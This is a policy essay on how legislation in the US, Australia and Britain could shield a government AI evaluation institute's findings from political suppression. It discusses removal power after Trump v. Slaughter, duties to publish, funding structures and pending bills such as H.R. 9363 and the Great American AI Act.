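A law can protect an evaluator's findings even if the evaluator's director can be fired. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the president may dismiss the heads of agencies that exercise executive power, so American reformers can no longer count on protecting a director from dismissal. Congress can still set a deadline for publishing findings, require written reasons for withholding any, and have the evaluator report to legislators and ministers at the same time. The bills now before Congress do almost none of this and would mainly give the American center a legal basis, a budget and a name.

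### A rule against dictating conclusions

The executive branch created the American center and could decide to close it. A statute would leave that decision to Congress, but it would do little to protect the findings unless it also limited what officials could tell the evaluators to write.

Australia's Office of National Intelligence assesses foreign threats for the prime minister under a 2018 act. The prime minister may give the office's head directions, but not on the content or conclusions of an assessment. The office's predecessor had similar protection from 1977. Such a rule for an AI institute would let a minister order tests for biological risks before tests for cyber risks, but the minister could not order the institute to find a model safe.

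Iraq was the rule's hardest test. An Australian parliamentary committee found that the predecessor's judgments about Iraqi weapons had hardened abruptly in mid-September 2002, and raised the possibility that analysts had unconsciously responded to the government's policy. Philip Flood, a former head of the agency, reviewed the same period in 2004 and criticized the thin evidence but found no sign of political pressure. Both could be right, because analysts can guess what the government wants without being pressured. The rule gives an official a lawful reason to refuse an instruction, but it cannot prevent such guessing. It also gives officials no right to publish, and most of the office's work is secret.

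### Which agency should it belong to?

NIST has long experience in measurement, and companies are used to working with it. But it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job is to promote economic growth. Some lawmakers have therefore considered moving the center to the departments of Energy, State or War (the administration's name for Defense), according to Transformer.

The Energy Department and the Pentagon each have their own interests. The Energy Department has national security expertise, but it also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies that it would not want to lose over a harsh report. The Pentagon buys AI models and has been fighting Anthropic in court. Either department could give evaluators better access to classified knowledge about weapons, but both are used to keeping results secret.

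The National Transportation Safety Board is the best American example of an independent investigative agency. Congress separated it from the Transportation Department in 1974 so that it could criticize the department freely. The board investigates crashes, publishes its findings and recommends changes, but has no power to regulate. Although President Trump dismissed its vice chairman in May 2025, the board still blamed failures at the Federal Aviation Administration, among other causes, the following January for a collision over Washington that had killed 67 people. An AI institute would find this arrangement harder to copy, because the public demands a report after a crash but not on an unreleased model. A small independent agency would also need its own lawyers and secure computers, and would have no cabinet secretary to defend its budget.

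A contractor could also do the testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research center that an outside organization would run for the Commerce Department. Caltech manages NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory this way. Such a center could pay more than the civil service and let its researchers publish.

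The proposal includes criticism of the model's record. Experts consulted in an earlier study thought the best sponsors set a laboratory's goals and left the methods to its scientists. But when the Energy Department tightened oversight of its laboratories, some complained of micromanagement. Others have criticized how agencies renew these contracts. Renewal is the main risk for an evaluator, since a department that can't dismiss a contractor's scientists can still end the contract. The proposed laboratory would also help promote American AI exports, so it would have the same conflict of interest as the existing center.

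### Who may dismiss the director?

By law, a president could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025, Trump dismissed Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter because her service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such limits.

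The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to supervise and remove the officials who use it (DLA Piper, 2026). According to Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency*, the holding covers the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. On the same day, the Court declined to let Trump remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor, Vastly Expands Presidential Removal Authority* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the central bank has a distinct constitutional status. An AI institute could hardly claim the same status, since the Court had already linked the Federal Reserve's position to the history of the early national banks.

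Congress may still be able to protect a more junior official. In 1886 and again in 1988, the Court let Congress limit the removal of "inferior officers," who work under someone the president appoints. The director of an AI center, appointed by the Commerce Secretary, would probably be one. A director who only tested models and published results would have a stronger claim than one who also licensed companies, because the 1988 decision relied partly on the official's limited duties. But the new ruling contains the sentence "the President may remove his subordinates at will," as quoted in HR Law Watch's *Supreme Court Affirms Presidential Power to Fire Executive Agency Officials at Will* (2026). If Congress limited the director's removal, it should expect a court to strike down the limit.

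A fixed term is legally safer but gives weaker protection. The commissioner of labor statistics has a four-year term, and Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer less than halfway through hers. The term at least made it obvious that her tenure had been cut short. When Chris Fall left the AI center after three months, the Commerce Department could call his appointment temporary because no law set its length.

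### What Congress can still require

Rules that require notice and written reasons do not stop a president from removing anyone, so they should be easier to defend in court, but they are also easier to ignore. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that Trump had broken the law by dismissing inspectors general without giving Congress 30 days' notice. She did not reinstate them, partly because he could then have given notice and dismissed them again.

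Legal duties to publish have been more effective. In March 2025 the White House budget office took down a website where the law required it to post its decisions about when agencies could spend their money. It argued that the posts revealed sensitive deliberations. Watchdog groups sued, a judge ordered the office to restore the site, and it did so in August after an appeals court refused to block the order. The groups won because the statute specified exactly what the office had to post and when.

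A duty to publish AI findings would need exceptions for security, and judges usually defer to officials on security matters. An administration could therefore classify everything and still comply. To prevent this, the law could require at least a public register of tests and grades, even when the rest is secret.

Nobody has tested whether Congress could copy Australia's rule after *Slaughter*. A president who may dismiss an official at will might claim the right to dictate what that official writes. Congress could avoid the dispute by requiring the center to disclose any change it makes to a finding on outside orders. The president could still order changes, but readers would know about them.

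### The Pentagon's testing office

The United States already has an evaluator that reports to Congress on products its own department wants to buy, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created the position in 1983, after complaints that the Pentagon was buying weapons without testing them under realistic conditions. The president appoints the director, and the Senate confirms them. The director works for the Defense Secretary but is independent of the officials who develop and buy weapons, and can speak to the secretary without those officials' approval.

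The director's annual report goes to the secretary and to Congress at the same time. The secretary may add comments, but they don't replace the director's text. A major weapon cannot normally move to full-rate production until the director has reported on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works. Officials could still overrule the director of an AI evaluation institute who had the same rights, but legislators would know they had done so.

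In 1985 the Pentagon canceled the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun after disappointing tests, having spent about $1.8 billion on it. But a department can work around testing rules, as with the F-35 fighter. Unfinished tests helped delay approval of full-rate production until March 2024, but by then the manufacturer had delivered about 1,000 jets as low-rate production. If a law required testing only before a "full" release, AI companies could similarly avoid it by calling a wide release a preview.

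In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its government staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. He said this would remove duplicated work and save more than $300 million a year. Critics in Congress warned that the military would field weapons with undiscovered faults. The office kept all its legal powers, including its right to report to Congress. The law also required it to have "sufficient" staff but gave no number, so Hegseth could decide how many were sufficient.

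### Yearly or multi-year money

A legislature that funds an evaluator annually can punish it for an unwelcome report within months. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 by ending its funding, but never repealed the law that created it.

Permanent funding has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't protect an agency from an administration that controls its leadership. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve without a yearly vote in Congress, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. But in February 2025 the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, declined to take its next payment. Later that year Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by nearly half.

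The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* suggests a compromise of a five-year authorization and a multi-year appropriation with its own budget line. The Government Accountability Office would review the center after three years, and the National Academies would study its scientific rigor. The separate budget line would make a cut visible, and an outside review would give legislators a better basis for one than a minister's opinion. The memo estimates yearly costs at $67 million to $155 million. If Congress provided too little, a foundation supporting NIST might help, but that would be risky if AI companies could donate to it.

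### The AI Security and Innovation Act

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the center into law. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026. The table follows the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). The committee also adopted at least two amendments to that text by voice vote, according to House Science Committee Democrats.

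| Clause | Effect | Does it protect findings? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Establishes the center within NIST for five years | It protects the center, not its findings |
| Director | The Commerce Secretary appoints the director; no fixed term or limit on dismissal | No |
| Choice of models | The director must evaluate both American models and those of foreign adversaries | Partly, because it makes one-sided testing harder to defend |
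| "Integrity" | Publications must follow NIST's internal review, as far as the director finds practicable | Partly, but only once the center decides to publish |
| Publication | The director "may" publish evaluations | Barely, since there is no duty to publish |
| White House access | The director may send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the science office | Partly, because Commerce could not keep them from the White House |
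| Confidentiality | The center needs a company's consent to publish information the company supplied | No, and it could restrict what the center publishes |
| Annual report | The Commerce Secretary reports to two committees on the center's budget, goals and staffing, and on foreign competition | Barely, because the report need not list evaluations |
| Money and hiring | Authorizes $20 million a year and up to 15 specially paid experts | No |

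The "integrity" clause sounds like the most important one, but it was added late and does not appear in the earlier version, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). The clause would have settled whether NIST's editorial review applies to model evaluations, though the director could still have decided that a full review was impracticable. It would not have prevented the June halt to publication, because withholding a report does not break any review rules.

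The publication clause at least lets the director decide whether to publish. A White House official who wanted to stop a report would have to persuade the director or get the Commerce Secretary to replace them. But the director has no fixed term and no protection against dismissal, so that might not take long. Transformer argues that writing the center into law would help insulate it from political influence. It would help against attempts to abolish the center, but would do little to prevent other kinds of interference.

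Companies would gain more certain protection than evaluators. The confidentiality clause covers what a company gives the center, so it should not cover scores the center produces. But a company could argue that a finding reveals something the company shared in confidence about the model. Adding a sentence stating that the center's own results do not need a company's consent would prevent that argument.

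The substitute also changed who decides which AI systems the center's work covers. In the first version, NIST's head would have defined those systems, acting through the center's director. The substitute requires them to coordinate with the White House science office, the Director of National Intelligence and the cybersecurity agency. These offices know things about threats that NIST does not, but they would also gain an early say over what the center tests.

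An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Roll Call reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. Transformer attributes the $20 million figure to a House limit on new spending in bills.

In August, Modern Action, a website that tracks legislation, still listed the committee vote as the bill's latest action. Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The same deadline applies to the Future of AI Innovation Act, which four senators introduced in February and which would write the center into law. MeriTalk reported that an earlier version cleared a Senate committee in 2024 but went no further.

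### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released a more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the draft would authorize $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029 and let it charge fees. The center would license private auditors, and every AI developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one. Auditors would check whether developers followed their own safety plans and whether those plans were adequate. The center could revoke the license of an auditor that was not independent enough.

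The summary lists no protection for the center's own findings. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, as in the other bill. The draft would bar AI companies from retaliating against employees who report violations of federal AI law, but that protection would not cover a government evaluator whose superior had suppressed a result.

The auditors' findings would be safer from suppression because they would go to the center and to any state attorney general who chose to receive them. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, says shared enforcement is meant to ensure that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure." A White House that wanted to suppress an audit would have to deal with officials in other parties and other states. The summary does not provide for sharing the center's own evaluations with the states, though that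 would have been a simple extension.

The funding needs more care because it could encourage leniency. The center would collect fees from the auditors it licensed and from the developers it tested. Developers would choose and pay their auditors, so they could pick lenient ones. A fixed fee that went to the Treasury, with no link to how many licenses the center granted, would reduce the center's own incentive to be lenient.

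The draft's sponsors never introduced it as a single bill. It would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Most Democrats opposed that, and in Transformer's view this had all but ended the draft's chances in this Congress. In July, lawmakers introduced a separate bill containing the draft's rules on audits and transparency, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

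### The missing British bill

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said that the government would make AI companies' voluntary testing commitments legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. The government appears never to have published a bill to do this. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a private member's bill in March 2025 that would create an AI Authority to coordinate regulators but would not give the institute a legal basis.

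An "arm's-length" body could have very little legal independence from ministers. An executive agency, for example, runs its own daily business but remains legally part of its department, and ministers can set one up without a statute. A body with its own act of Parliament can have duties that ministers must respect.

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which forecasts the public finances, is of the second kind. A 2011 act gives it complete discretion over how it does its work. The chancellor needs the consent of a parliamentary committee to appoint or dismiss its chair. *Slaughter* would make this protection hard to copy in the United States, but nothing similar prevents Parliament from giving it to UK AISI's director.

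Even so, in September 2022 Chancellor Kwasi Kwarteng announced large tax cuts without asking the office for a forecast, although it had offered to produce one. Bond prices fell sharply, and many observers partly blamed the missing forecast. In 2024 Parliament gave the office power to assess major tax and spending plans on its own initiative. UK AISI would need a similar power to choose which models it tests, because a minister who can't change a finding may not ask for the test.

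### Should elected governments accept these limits?

The *Slaughter* majority's reasoning is partly about democratic accountability. Voters can punish a president for what an agency does only if the president controls it. An AI institute that nobody could direct might spend public money on the risks its staff prefer to study, or publish something harmful without being accountable to anyone.

Australia's division of authority answers much of this objection, because the elected government still sets the priorities and the budget. But a minister could still steer a conclusion by setting a narrow priority, so the law should require ministers to set priorities in writing and publish them, with a delay where secrecy is necessary.

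Independence could also leave the institute ignored, as the American center already is. One remedy, proposed in the Federation of American Scientists' memo, is to make the center's director the president's principal adviser on AI risks, with a right to contribute to the President's Daily Brief. This would give the director influence, but also a reason to avoid annoying the president.

Another remedy, based on the example of the Pentagon's testing office, is to require the evaluator's finding before someone else can make a decision. Congress could require the Commerce Department to obtain the center's written assessment before it restricts or clears a model on security grounds, and to send a copy to the relevant committees. The department could reject the assessment but would have to consider it. In an emergency, a one-page assessment within two days would be enough.

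The Great American AI Act would go further and give the evaluator power of its own. A single agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, already crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets safety standards, as ABC News points out. Companies take an evaluator more seriously if it can license auditors or revoke their licenses, but they also have more reason to lobby it and the politicians who control its budget. OpenAI has already urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. That may be sincere, but a company's support is weaker evidence of good testing once the center can affect the company's business.

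A regulator may also hesitate to publish a finding that shows its own earlier approval was wrong. Congress could avoid this by having a separate office in the Commerce Department license auditors and leaving the center to test models. The center could then report that a licensed auditor had missed a serious flaw without criticizing its own licensing decision.
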